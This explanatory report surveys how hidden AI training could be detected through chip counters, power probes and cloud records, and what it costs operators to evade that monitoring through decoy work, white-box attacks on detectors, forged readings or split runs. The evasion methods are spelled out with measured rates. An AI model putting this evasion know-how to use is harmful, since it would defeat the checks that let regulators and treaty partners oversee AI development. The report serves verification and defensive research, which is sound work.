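# What It Costs to Hide or Falsify AI Computing from Hardware and Cloud Monitoring

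## What monitors can see and how the cost of hiding is measured

Compute monitoring means checking from outside what a cluster of AI chips is doing. Its main use would be enforcing rules on training large AI models. During training, a cluster adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. During inference, it runs the finished model to produce outputs. Many proposed rules restrict large training runs but not inference, so a monitor has to tell the two apart even though the same machines can do both.

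The operator is whoever runs the monitored work. The verifier is the outside party that checks it, which may be a regulator, a treaty inspector or a cloud company. An operator who wants to train in breach of a rule can try to hide the training, but hiding it usually slows the work, lowers model quality, requires spending on equipment or risks discovery. If these drawbacks are large, a fairly crude monitor may be enough to deter the operator, but if they are close to zero, even a monitor with an excellent record against honest customers is worth little.

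### Legal thresholds and the proposal to monitor

Governments have mostly classified training runs by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of the work. From October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center processor (GPU), performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s a year at full rate, and 10^25 would take about 320.

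These thresholds rely largely on developers to count their own operations and report the total. Self-reporting may be enough for a company that fears its home regulator, but it is hardly a sufficient basis for a treaty between two rival states.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system with three parts. Firmware on each chip saves a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model weights in the chip's memory at random times. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights, so that inspectors can test whether training as recorded would produce the hashed weights. Governments track chips from the factory onward so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

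Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share x of an owner's chips, and each of those chips has a probability y of having saved a snapshot that would reveal the run. Then s random inspections all miss with probability (1 − xy)^s, and the verifier raises s until that probability is low enough. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 60 chip inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would take 24,300 inspections a year. This kind of monitoring suits rules on the very largest runs, because the number of inspections, and therefore the cost, rises quickly for smaller ones.

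Shavit treats the inspected party, which may be a company under domestic oversight or a state under an international agreement, as a "covert adversary" that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit acknowledges a gap in the design. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and in 2023 there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network, and so should save snapshots, or doing exempt work. Some fraction of chips would therefore have to go without the logging firmware. Much of the later measurement work tries to close this gap by recognizing training from its physical effects, without reading anyone's code or weights.

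### The anatomy of a training step

Training repeats a short cycle called a step. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and score its predictions. In the backward pass, they work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. These results form the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so training on a token (a word or fragment of one) takes about three times the computation of just running the model on it. On a cluster, each chip commonly handles only part of the batch, so the chips exchange their gradients and combine them. Finally, the optimizer update uses the combined gradient to compute new weights.

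Many runs do several forward and backward passes, called micro-batches, before each exchange and update, and an operator can vary how many.

Inference runs only the forward pass, with no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimizer update. Chips that share a large model still pass data to each other while serving it, but this traffic has a different purpose from gradient exchange and usually a different pattern.

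Both passes consist of dense arithmetic and draw a lot of power. During the gradient exchange the chips mostly wait for data, and their power falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a model of data-center load in which power falls by about 30% and computing takes up 55–80% of each step. Earlier researchers took these values from published measurements. All the chips in a synchronous run pause together, so their dips add up, and a meter on the whole facility can register this pattern, called the iteration cadence, repeating roughly once a second. The cadence barely shows on a single card, which doesn't have to wait for other cards. On one NVIDIA A100, an older data-center GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

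The optimizer update is clearest in measurements taken much closer to the chip. Memory speed, not arithmetic speed, limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power. In the recordings from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the update was the most recognizable part of a training step. It generally appears as a short, deep dip in the current at the GPU's supply cable, with distinctive frequency content. The dip shrinks when training changes fewer weights, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed.

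None of these marks is proof of training. An inference server adds and drops requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues model its power draw as varying widely with no regular period. However, they built that part of the model themselves and have not checked it against measured traces. They also note that some permitted work does produce a regular pulse, such as bulk evaluation jobs that send one batch after another through a model. The facility meter detects only a periodic schedule, and a verifier who relies on it to identify training can mistake other work for training or miss training that is taking place.

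### Points of observation

Counters, the readings a chip reports about itself, are the source of data closest to the work. Rahman and Tajdari use nine that NVIDIA's standard management software supplies once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the host computer. Polling them does not measurably slow the work and reveals nothing about the model's content. Their weakness is that they are read by software that the machine's owner controls.

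A probe on the supply cable, owned by the verifier, avoids that route. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a coil around the wires that feed one GPU and sample the current ten million times a second, though almost all the useful signal is below 20 kHz. The probe is faster and more independent than the counters, but it measures one quantity where they measure nine. It also requires physical access to the monitored hardware and probably a lasting presence on site.

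Rack and facility meters are further from the chips than the cable probe, and easier to install and seal. They take around ten readings a second, about a millionth of the probe's rate, and measure the combined power draw of many chips and jobs after power supplies and any energy storage have smoothed it. Kimpson and colleagues find in simulation that two readings a second are enough to follow the cadence, provided each reading averages over no more than half a second.

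Monitors can measure a site's power use from outside, through the electricity grid. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 American households. This load is large and steady enough to stand out on its own meter, but not on one shared with a factory or a large office, where inspectors would have to visit the site to find it.

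Monitoring the network between chips requires separate tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that intercept the data that chips exchange and check whether it matches the declared use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors restricting the traffic. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would communicate freely with each other, but the group's outside connection would have enough bandwidth for inference text and too little for training gradients.

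The monitoring data farthest from the chips is a cloud provider's record of who rented which machines, for how long, and how heavily they used them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) reports that cloud companies typically already collect a wide variety of such high-level data. The paper lists as an open problem whether anyone can use this data to classify workloads reliably when customers add noise or spread their jobs over several accounts.

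No single monitoring method covers everything. Baker and colleagues treat built-in chip features, network taps and analog sensors such as power meters as three largely independent layers, and add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The chip features give the fullest view of what the hardware did, but they pose severe security problems, including suppliers whom the other side does not trust. Taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware, but Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around all three technical layers until research on them has progressed substantially.

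### Two kinds of operator and their options

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant from a hardware operator. The tenant rents GPU time and controls its own programs, but not the host's operating system, the layer that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. It can therefore change what the chip does, but it cannot falsify the readings that the provider's software collects. The hardware operator owns or runs the facility and controls the whole software stack, the job schedule and the power equipment. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold against a hardware operator only if protected hardware guarantees that the readings are real. So a detection rate measured on counters applies much more directly to a cloud company checking its tenants than to one state checking another.

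Both can use disguise, which means altering the training so that it resembles something permitted, for instance by mixing in decoy work (permitted computation that masks the signature) or making the steps irregular. The verifier then gets accurate readings of an altered workload. Because the alteration has to happen on the same chips as the training, it tends to use up capacity or make learning less efficient.

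Falsification corrupts the evidence without changing the workload. An owner might invent counter values or replay values recorded during an authorized job. Training then continues at or near full speed, and Gargiulo and Kulp observe that no improvement to the classifier can detect the substitution, because the signal it receives is ordinary. Independent sensors can be fooled too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) considers an operator who cannot touch the verifier's probe but runs training while the verifier is recording its reference sample of permitted work, so that the monitor later accepts training as normal. The cost of falsification comes from defeating the protections and from the consequences if an inspector finds out, so it can't be measured in tokens per second.

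A tenant can also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each hosts less than the reportable amount, a practice called compute structuring. An owner can spread a run over many small sites, some of them undeclared. Distributed training methods make this workable because each "island" of chips holds its own copy of the model, trains alone for a while, and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. Parshall borrows two terms from arms control. Correctness means that known chips are doing what their owner declared, and completeness means that the verifier knows about all the chips. Counters, probes and facility meters help check correctness, but they provide no information about undeclared sites.

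### Measures of cost

Early papers had to guess the overhead of disguising a workload. Scher and Thiergart thought many monitoring methods based on power or bandwidth seemed easy to fool, "e.g., by making training 20% slower in order to look like inference", and that a state could accept that slowdown. The 20% figure was an illustration, not an experimental result. The first measurements came in 2026, and the papers report them in two ways.

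Let r0 be the speed of undisguised training in tokens per second, and r the speed under the disguise, counting only tokens that really train the model. The throughput penalty is the share of speed lost:

p = 1 − r/r0

The extra time per token is

c = r0/r − 1

Since r/r0 equals 1 − p, c = p/(1 − p) and p = c/(1 + c). The two measures are nearly equal for small losses but diverge for large ones, because p can never exceed 100% while c has no upper limit. A penalty of 69.3% leaves 30.7% of normal speed, so each token takes 3.26 times as long and c is 226%. A reader who compared that 69.3% directly with a c of 159% from another paper would rank the two disguises in the wrong order.

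| Source of the figure | Reported as | Speed left | Throughput penalty p | Extra time per token c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, guess | p | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, lowest measured | p | 72% | 28.1% | 39% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, jittered step timing | c | 39% | 61% | 159% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, highest measured | p | 31% | 69.3% | 226% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, drifting step timing | c | 22% | 78% | 356% |

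The measured penalty also depends on the choice of r0. Gargiulo and Kulp compare every disguise, including the one built on LoRA, with full fine-tuning of the same model. Undisguised LoRA generally runs much faster than full fine-tuning, so an operator who wanted only a LoRA fine-tune loses more speed than the published penalty.

Throughput alone can understate the cost of a disguise, because some disguises process tokens as fast as ever but learn less from each one, for instance by bunching the data into a few very large batches. The learning cost is the extra training computation the disguise requires to reach the same model quality. Kimpson and colleagues measure it by dividing the tokens a disguised run used by the tokens an honest run needs to reach the same final loss (the model's prediction error), then subtracting one. One of their disguises had an expected throughput cost of zero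 and a learning cost of 93%, though they measured this on a model of only 30 million parameters.

When a disguise has both costs, they multiply. With learning cost L, reaching a given quality on the same chips takes (1 + c)(1 + L) times as long. If c is 100% and L is 50%, the work takes three times as long as originally scheduled, compared with two and a half times if the costs were added.

Equipment cost is money spent to avoid slowing the training. An owner might put energy storage between the chips and the meter, charging it while the chips wait and discharging it while they compute, so that the meter registers a flat load. According to Kimpson and colleagues, this requires power electronics sized for the full swing in load, wears the storage with every training step, and loses energy on each cycle. The owner could instead buy more chips. With a penalty of p, keeping to the original schedule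 takes at least 1/(1 − p) times the hardware, or 3.26 times at 69.3%, and the owner must then hide or explain the extra chips.

Whether a delay deters anyone depends on how long a run can usefully last, because a slow run is eventually overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at about 740 days, assuming that an international agreement has already slowed yearly progress to 6% in hardware and 50% in algorithms, and yearly growth in spending to 3%. A run that takes 180 days when done honestly would reach that limit only at c = 311%, or a penalty of 76%. Every penalty that Gargiulo and Kulp measured is smaller. On those assumptions, a patient operator could accept the slowdown and still finish a model worth having, so deterrence would have to come from the other drawbacks of hiding, above all the risk of discovery during the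 longer run. Faster progress would shorten the longest worthwhile run and make the same slowdown a stronger deterrent.

That risk depends on the detection rate, how long the verifier watches, and what follows an alarm. Detectors judge readings in windows of a few seconds to a few minutes, but a large run lasts weeks or months. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, yet the verifier still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. The verifier also cannot simply multiply the rates for individual windows, because the windows are not independent. The runs that escaped did so because their settings stayed favorable to hiding all day, and for most of them more watching would not have helped.

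### Detection rates and false alarms

A monitor that flagged every window would have a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of permitted windows that the monitor wrongly flags. To judge how far to trust an alarm, the verifier needs to know both rates and how common training is.

Rahman and Tajdari report that their counter-based classifier detects 98.90% of training windows and wrongly flags 3.06% of the others. Suppose a cloud company uses it where 1% of windows are training. Out of 10,000 windows, it would flag about 99 of the 100 training windows and 303 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so about 75% of its flags would be false alarms. If only one window in a thousand were training, about 97% of flags would be false alarms.

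Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their flagged windows were training. This doesn't contradict the point above, because their three percentages together imply that about 54% of all the windows in their data were training. Test collections tend to have a high share of whatever researchers want to detect, because they need plenty of examples of it. Training may make up a smaller share of a cloud company's ordinary traffic.

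Cutting the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising a detection rate that is already close to 100%. If training still makes up 1% of windows, perfect detection would leave the share of alarms that are correct at about 25%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 91%.

Monitors usually reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated evidence. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong, and it recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though the true rate could be several times higher or lower because the estimate rests on a single event. Longer observation produces fewer false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues combine a whole day of five-minute windows into one running score for a facility, and had three false alarms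 in 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run.

Monitoring for longer removes only the errors that vary from one window to the next. A permitted job that really does pulse once a second will look suspicious in every window, so a day of readings makes the verifier more confident in a false alarm. To clear the job, the verifier needs another kind of evidence, such as readings from a second type of sensor, access to the code, or re-execution, which means running the declared work again on trusted hardware to see whether the result matches.

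## Testing on-chip counters against disguised training

Most of the evidence on how well counters detect disguised training comes from a June 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They wrote both the detector and the disguises, improving each in turn, and assumed throughout that the counter readings were genuine.

### The readings and the classifier

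The data come from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were neither, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. No machine had more than eight GPUs. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, which is a very small sample of a job that would last weeks.

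The software cuts each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and computes 166 features for each window. Some features are simple averages, and others capture change over time, such as whether memory use is climbing or power rises and falls at regular intervals. A random forest then labels the window by combining the votes of many decision trees. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount.

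The features that track change matter because a single reading can't distinguish training from all other work. Training does many operations for each byte it moves from memory, but so does some permitted work. On an H100, 101 of 286 configurations without training (35%) fell inside the range typical of training, and processing a prompt with a language model can match training almost exactly. The version of the detector meant for deployment first tests whether the work is AI and, if so, whether it is training. For the second test it doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because an operator could set those to match an inference job.

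The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly across the whole collection. The test kept each run's windows together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had trained on. But the collection includes the disguised runs, and the classifier had generally trained on other runs with the same disguise, so 98.2% measures its accuracy on familiar kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote 98.2% as the average for unseen disguises, which is 92.2%.

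On undisguised work, a classifier trained on eight of the GPU models scored at least 99.4% on the ninth. One trained only on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center chips, but a regulator could easily collect readings from more than one kind of GPU. Cutting the readings from 30 seconds to five lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Counters give a coarse view of the work, but a verifier could get a much more detailed one from a profiler, a tool that programmers use to find out why their code is slow. *Wave* (2026), whose developers publish their code under the name sept-usc, uses NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, to check the size of the model that a cloud company is running for its customers. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, which means that the profiled work takes 13 to 54 times as long as usual. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling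 Guide*, profiling can be slow because a GPU can count only a limited number of kinds of event at once. To collect many measurements, the profiler has to run each small piece of the program several times, restoring the memory to its earlier state before each repeat.

A verifier could profile only occasionally. At those overheads, profiling a thousandth of the work would add 1.2–5.3% to the total running time. But the profiler inserts its own code into the program it measures, so an operator would probably notice it and could pause training until the profiling ended. Polling the counters does not alert the operator in this way. Wave also tests something different, whether a model is at least or at most as large as its owner says, so its accuracy cannot be compared directly with the 98.2%.

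### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new disguises aimed at the current detector's weak points, measured how often the detector still caught the training, and then retrained it with examples of the new disguises. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. For each family, they also ran an unseen-disguise test, in which the retrained detector had examples of other disguises but none from that family. The ranges below run from the hardest disguise in each round to the easiest.

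| Round | What the disguises change | Detected with no disguises in the training data | Detected by the previous round's detector | Detected after retraining, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Memory use, or resemblance to non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Resemblance to inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Several features together, idle time, rarer weight updates | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
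| 4, several GPUs | How the GPUs share and time the work | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, white-box | Whatever the round 4 detector relied on | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

When the training data did include the family, the detector caught 100% in every round.

In the unseen-disguise test, detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 disguise families whose designer had no access to the detector's internals. Including the two white-box families, whose designer did have access, the average was 92.2%. Detection was 100% for nine of the 20 families and below 90% for five: white-box LoRA (42.6%), training at low utilization (59.1%), a feedback controller that steers the GPU's readings (80.4%), dilution with decoy inference (87.3%), and white-box full fine-tuning (87.4%). Both averages weight every family equally, but an operator who could find out which disguises work best would choose one of these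 five and face its lower detection rate.

Some of the apparent progress between rounds may come simply from having more examples. According to the paper's appendix, the detector in each unseen-disguise test had trained only on disguises from the same round and earlier ones. If so, the detector that caught 59.1% of low-utilization training had seen just two other families, and the final version might do better. (The main text describes training on all the other families, so the point is uncertain.)

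The paper also gives no false-alarm rates by round. The 3.06% quoted earlier is from the test on the whole collection. A verifier could lower the alarm threshold to catch more of the difficult disguises, but would then flag more honest customers, and the paper does not report how many more for each of the weak families.

### Why retraining does not carry over to new disguises

A detector trained without any disguised workloads caught 0% of those disguised by the feedback controller. The rate rose to 80.4% when the training data included other disguises, and to 100% when it included this one.

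A random forest uses yes-or-no tests to divide all possible windows into regions, and each region takes the label of the training examples inside it. A disguise succeeds by moving the readings into a region where every example so far was permitted work. Once the verifier adds examples of the disguise and retrains the forest, the boundaries there change and detection recovers. A different disguise may move the readings into another region where all the examples are still permitted work, so retraining on one disguise helps against another only to the extent that the two produce similar readings.

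For this reason Rahman and Tajdari added new features as well as new examples. In round 3 they added features based on things that training can hardly avoid, including the energy used over the window and how closely power and memory use move together. They argue that an operator can spread training's extra energy use over time but not eliminate it. In round 5 they added features that track how memory use settles at the start of a run, along with more examples of ordinary inference on models of similar size. These changes probably help explain why unseen disguises so often fail, but the 42.6% for white-box LoRA shows that disguises can still succeed.

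A one-class detector doesn't need examples of disguises. It learns what readings from one kind of work look like and measures how far new readings are from them. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, from the same conference, applies this method to power readings from a single GPU. Its detector was trained only on recordings of Llama language models in training. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to that reference, while inference and the training of an image model were further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

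A detector of this kind could help a verifier confirm a declaration that a machine is training a language model, but it is much less suited to catching an operator who denies training. Disguising training makes the readings less like those of ordinary training, so the detector would classify the work as something else. Kimpson instead fits the one-class model to the declared, permitted work and flags whatever differs from it. The operator then has to imitate particular permitted jobs closely, which is harder than merely not looking like training. However, Kimpson's readings come from a probe on the supply cable, and counters read once a second may not hold enough detail for the same method.

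### Training spread over several GPUs

Rules on large training runs concern clusters with thousands of GPUs, so the multi-GPU results are more relevant to them than the others. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise on data-center machines with up to eight GPUs. Some mixed training with decoy inference, including one that staggered the timing to spread out traffic between GPUs. Another made gradient exchanges less frequent. The detector caught at least 99.6% of each family, even without examples of that family to learn from.

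Training on several GPUs is harder to disguise because the chips depend on each other. An operator training on one GPU can pause or slow it freely, but in a synchronous run across several, slowing one makes the others wait for its gradients, which affects their readings too. Models too large for one chip create even more traffic. Each GPU stores only part of the weights, so it has to collect the rest from the others before it can compute, and afterwards the GPUs combine and divide up the gradients. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognize this exchange in training runs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and still recognized it when the disguise altered the communication pattern.

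None of the nine counters measures traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in the same machine, so the classifier must have detected the exchange through its effects on readings such as power and processor activity. NVIDIA's chips can report NVLink traffic through a separate set of counters, which a verifier could add.

The 99.6% figure still warrants some caution. The four families are similar, so when the test left one out, the detector had still trained on three others much like it. A substantially different disguise might be harder to detect. All four date from round 4, before the operator could examine the detector. Every run also took place inside a single machine, whereas a large training run connects many machines through a slower network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because it requires so much communication, but they haven't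 tested this. They also haven't tested an operator who writes custom low-level GPU code instead of working within PyTorch, the standard software for building models.

### The cost of decoy work

Rahman and Tajdari write that, with secure hardware in place, dilution and idle time leave the operator with a trade-off "whose economics are unviable at frontier scale". They did not measure that trade-off, and their paper, including its appendices, gives no throughput penalty for any of the 20 families.

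The only cost the researchers recorded is extra electricity. On a desktop computer, they compared the power drawn at the wall with the power the GPU reported. The difference was 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts for four families of disguise, including dilution, because these disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. An operator would hardly notice the expense, but a meter at the wall or on the rack might reveal activity that the GPU's own counters miss. A data-center server might not show the same gap.

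The anatomy of a training step gives a rough price for dilution. Count a decoy inference step as one unit of time and a training step, with its backward pass, as three. With N decoy steps for every training step, the share of the machine's time left for training is

3/(3 + N)

The throughput penalty p is then N/(3 + N), and the extra time per token c is N/3. Rahman and Tajdari tested dilution at N = 2, 5, 10 and 20, for which the formula gives these values:

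| Decoy steps per training step (N) | Time left for training | Throughput penalty p | Extra time per token c | Length of a 180-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 67% | 300 days |
| 5 | 38% | 63% | 167% | 480 days |
| 10 | 23% | 77% | 333% | 780 days |
| 20 | 13% | 87% | 667% | 1,380 days |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumption that training and decoy steps process batches of the same size equally efficiently, and they exclude the optimizer update, communication between GPUs and time lost switching between jobs. The closest measurements are from Gargiulo and Kulp, whose four disguises against a cable probe reduced training speed by 28.1–69.3%. Two of the four were forms of dilution.

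If Parshall is right that a run can usefully last about 740 days under an agreement that slows AI progress, the operator could use N = 5 within that limit, but N = 10 would slightly exceed it. At the levels Rahman and Tajdari tried, idle time slows training more than dilution does. Leaving a GPU idle 95% of the time would stretch the 180-day run to almost ten years, and in the unseen-disguise test they still detected an average of 97.6% across 11 versions of this disguise. For dilution, their tables give only one average, 87.3%, for all four values of N, so a verifier can't tell how much harder detection becomes as the operator accepts a greater slowdown, which is the relationship that matters most for deterrence.

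The expense and delay also deter some operators more than others. A 300-day delay might ruin a company in a commercial race, while a government or a group with other motives might be able to pay and wait.

### Decoy work that customers pay for

The arithmetic above treats the inference steps as waste, but an operator with real customers has to do that inference anyway.

Suppose a company with 10,000 GPUs needs 62.5% of its computing capacity to serve customers. It could reserve 6,250 GPUs for them and train openly on the other 3,750. It could also mix the two kinds of work on all 10,000 GPUs at N = 5, which leaves 37.5% of each GPU's time for training, equivalent to 3,750 GPUs. In this simple model, customers get the same service either way, and the hidden run takes as long as the open one. The 62.5% penalty applies only in comparison with a company that turns its customers away and trains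 on all its GPUs.

Mixing the work also creates engineering problems that the formula doesn't capture and that could be substantial. Every GPU needs enough memory for the customers' model plus the weights, gradients and optimizer data of the model in training. Customers may have to wait for a training step to finish, and the gradient exchange has to span 10,000 GPUs instead of 3,750.

The cost may be lower still if the servers have spare capacity, because the operator has already paid for that hardware. A company that buys enough GPUs to serve inference at its busiest hours leaves some of them underused the rest of the time. Kimpson includes this case among the disguises in the cable-probe study, running training as a second process that uses the capacity left over from the declared inference.

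A throughput penalty is therefore a weak deterrent for the companies with the largest inference businesses, some of which are also the most able to train large models. It is a stronger deterrent for an operator without customers, who must run decoy work that earns no revenue and might also struggle to explain who the inference is for.

No one yet knows how well counters would detect training mixed with real customer traffic. Rahman and Tajdari say their data lacks inference serving for many simultaneous users. Such traffic is irregular and might hide training better than their decoys did. It might also expose the training if the operator had to keep pausing training to answer customers promptly.

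### Operators who know how the detector works

In round 5, the operator could examine the round 4 detector. Some disguises arranged the training so that it filled less than half of any window the detector judged. Others ran a copy of the detector alongside the training and switched to different work whenever the copy's estimate rose. The most successful evaded the round 4 detector 94% of the time. After retraining with examples of these disguises, the detector caught them all, but when retrained without examples of white-box LoRA, it still missed more than half of that family.

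When decoy work surrounds LoRA's small updates, very little of the training signature remains. This is a serious problem for rules on fine-tuning, but it matters less for rules on the largest training runs, which build a model from scratch and need to adjust all of its weights.

Rahman and Tajdari call round 5, the white-box test, "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency in charge and stealing the classifier. That seems reasonable for a cloud company watching its tenants, since the company can keep the detector private and update it without notice. It is much less convincing for a treaty, where white-box access is the normal case. Each of two rival states would want to inspect the detector before accepting its results, because the other could have built it to raise false alarms or overlook certain kinds of training. Both would then receive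 it under the agreement, without anyone having to steal it.

If so, detection rates of 43–87% are too optimistic. The white-box disguises exploited the round 4 detector, but those rates come from a later detector that the operator had not examined. Under a treaty that gave both sides every new version, the operator could adapt to the version in use. The relevant result would then be from the detector the operator had studied, which caught between 6% and 100% of the training, depending on the disguise.

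One proposed remedy is to make the detector's design public but keep its measurement schedule secret and change it often. In Shavit's random chip inspections, the owner likewise knows the procedure but not which chips the inspectors will choose. Secret timing should work well against a disguise that depends on knowing when each measurement window begins, because if windows start at unpredictable times, some will fall mostly on training.

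An operator with a copy of the detector could test every possible window and train only when all of them looked safe. That would leave less time for training, so keeping the window secret would at least slow the operator down. Secrecy would do little against diluted LoRA, which leaves only a faint signature in any window. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether more white-box rounds would make the detector resistant in general or whether an operator who has the detector can always defeat it. They also leave open how much defeating it would slow training.

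## Checking that hardware readings are genuine

If an owner trains a model but sends readings from an earlier inference job to the verifier, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier analyzes only data from permitted work. It would then flag the owner only as often as it flags honest customers. Based on results for the whole test set, the detection rate would fall from 98.9% to about 3%.

### The cost of forged readings

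Disguising a run takes extra GPU time for every token. A disguise that halves the speed of a 10^26 FLOP run uses about 3,200 extra GPU-years on H100s. Forging the readings doesn't slow the run. The forging software has to be written once, but the owner can then copy it to every machine, so the cost per GPU falls as the run grows. Forging is therefore most attractive for the largest runs, which are the ones that most rules target.

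Unlike a disguise, tampering with the hardware may require the owner to work on every chip in the hidden run. If tampering ruins a share f of the chips, the owner has to start with 1/(1 − f) times as many, so the hardware costs the same as for a disguise that cuts throughput by f. Not counting labor, tamper protection would have to ruin about 28% of the chips to cost the owner as much as the cheapest disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

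Forging readings also carries a risk of exposure. If a disguised run raises an alarm, the operator can say that it was unusual but permitted work, and the readings will be true. False readings are much harder to explain, although sensors do sometimes fail. The expected cost of forging is roughly E + qS, where E is the engineering cost, q is the chance of exposure and S is the loss if it happens. Researchers have measured throughput penalties, but estimates of E, q and S are still largely guesswork. Under a treaty, S might be large enough to deter a state even if E were trivial, as long as q was not close to zero.

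Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant can't forge readings because the tenant doesn't control the host computer. Whether this is true depends on how the cloud company sets up its machines. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a common arrangement called pass-through, which assigns a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine. Only the driver inside that virtual machine has access to the GPU, and the standard counters come through the driver, so the cloud company would be relying on software in an environment that the tenant controls. The company could instead use the server's management controller, a small separate computer that can collect some of the same information without the driver.

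### The three protections

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need in addition to the classifier, including a tamper-resistant way to read the counters. Without it, an operator who controls the system software can return made-up values. Rahman and Tajdari suggest reading the counters inside an enclave, a sealed part of the chip that the owner's software can't alter, or through firmware that the chip checks before running.

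Commercial GPUs don't yet offer a way to check that their readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use.

Readings also need protection on their way to the verifier. If the chip signs each one with a key that never leaves the hardware, nobody in between can substitute readings from a permitted job, except by replaying old ones that the chip has already signed. To prevent replay, the verifier sends a fresh random number with each request, and the chip signs that number along with the reading. The verifier can then reject old readings because they contain the wrong number.

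NVIDIA's recent chips already have most of the features needed to show that readings are genuine. They hold private keys, sign statements about their firmware and settings, and reject replayed messages on the encrypted link to the host, where both ends count the messages. But nobody has yet extended the signed statements to the nine counters that the classifier uses.

The last protection is to verify the monitoring software, including the classifier, when it starts. Otherwise an operator could install a version that labels everything as inference. In secure boot, each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it. In attestation, the machine then sends the verifier signed evidence of what it is running. This protection is the most mature of the three. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and servers with suitable processors can attest a virtual machine,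 so a verifier could probably run its monitor in one today. However, an authentic monitor still produces a false result if it receives false readings. Until the chip protects the readings at their source, the other two protections add little against an owner.

### Confidential computing

NVIDIA designed the attestation in its Hopper and Blackwell chips for confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from whoever owns the machine. An Intel or AMD processor that supports this isolates the customer's virtual machine, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with that virtual machine. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which eight-GPU Hopper servers leave unencrypted.

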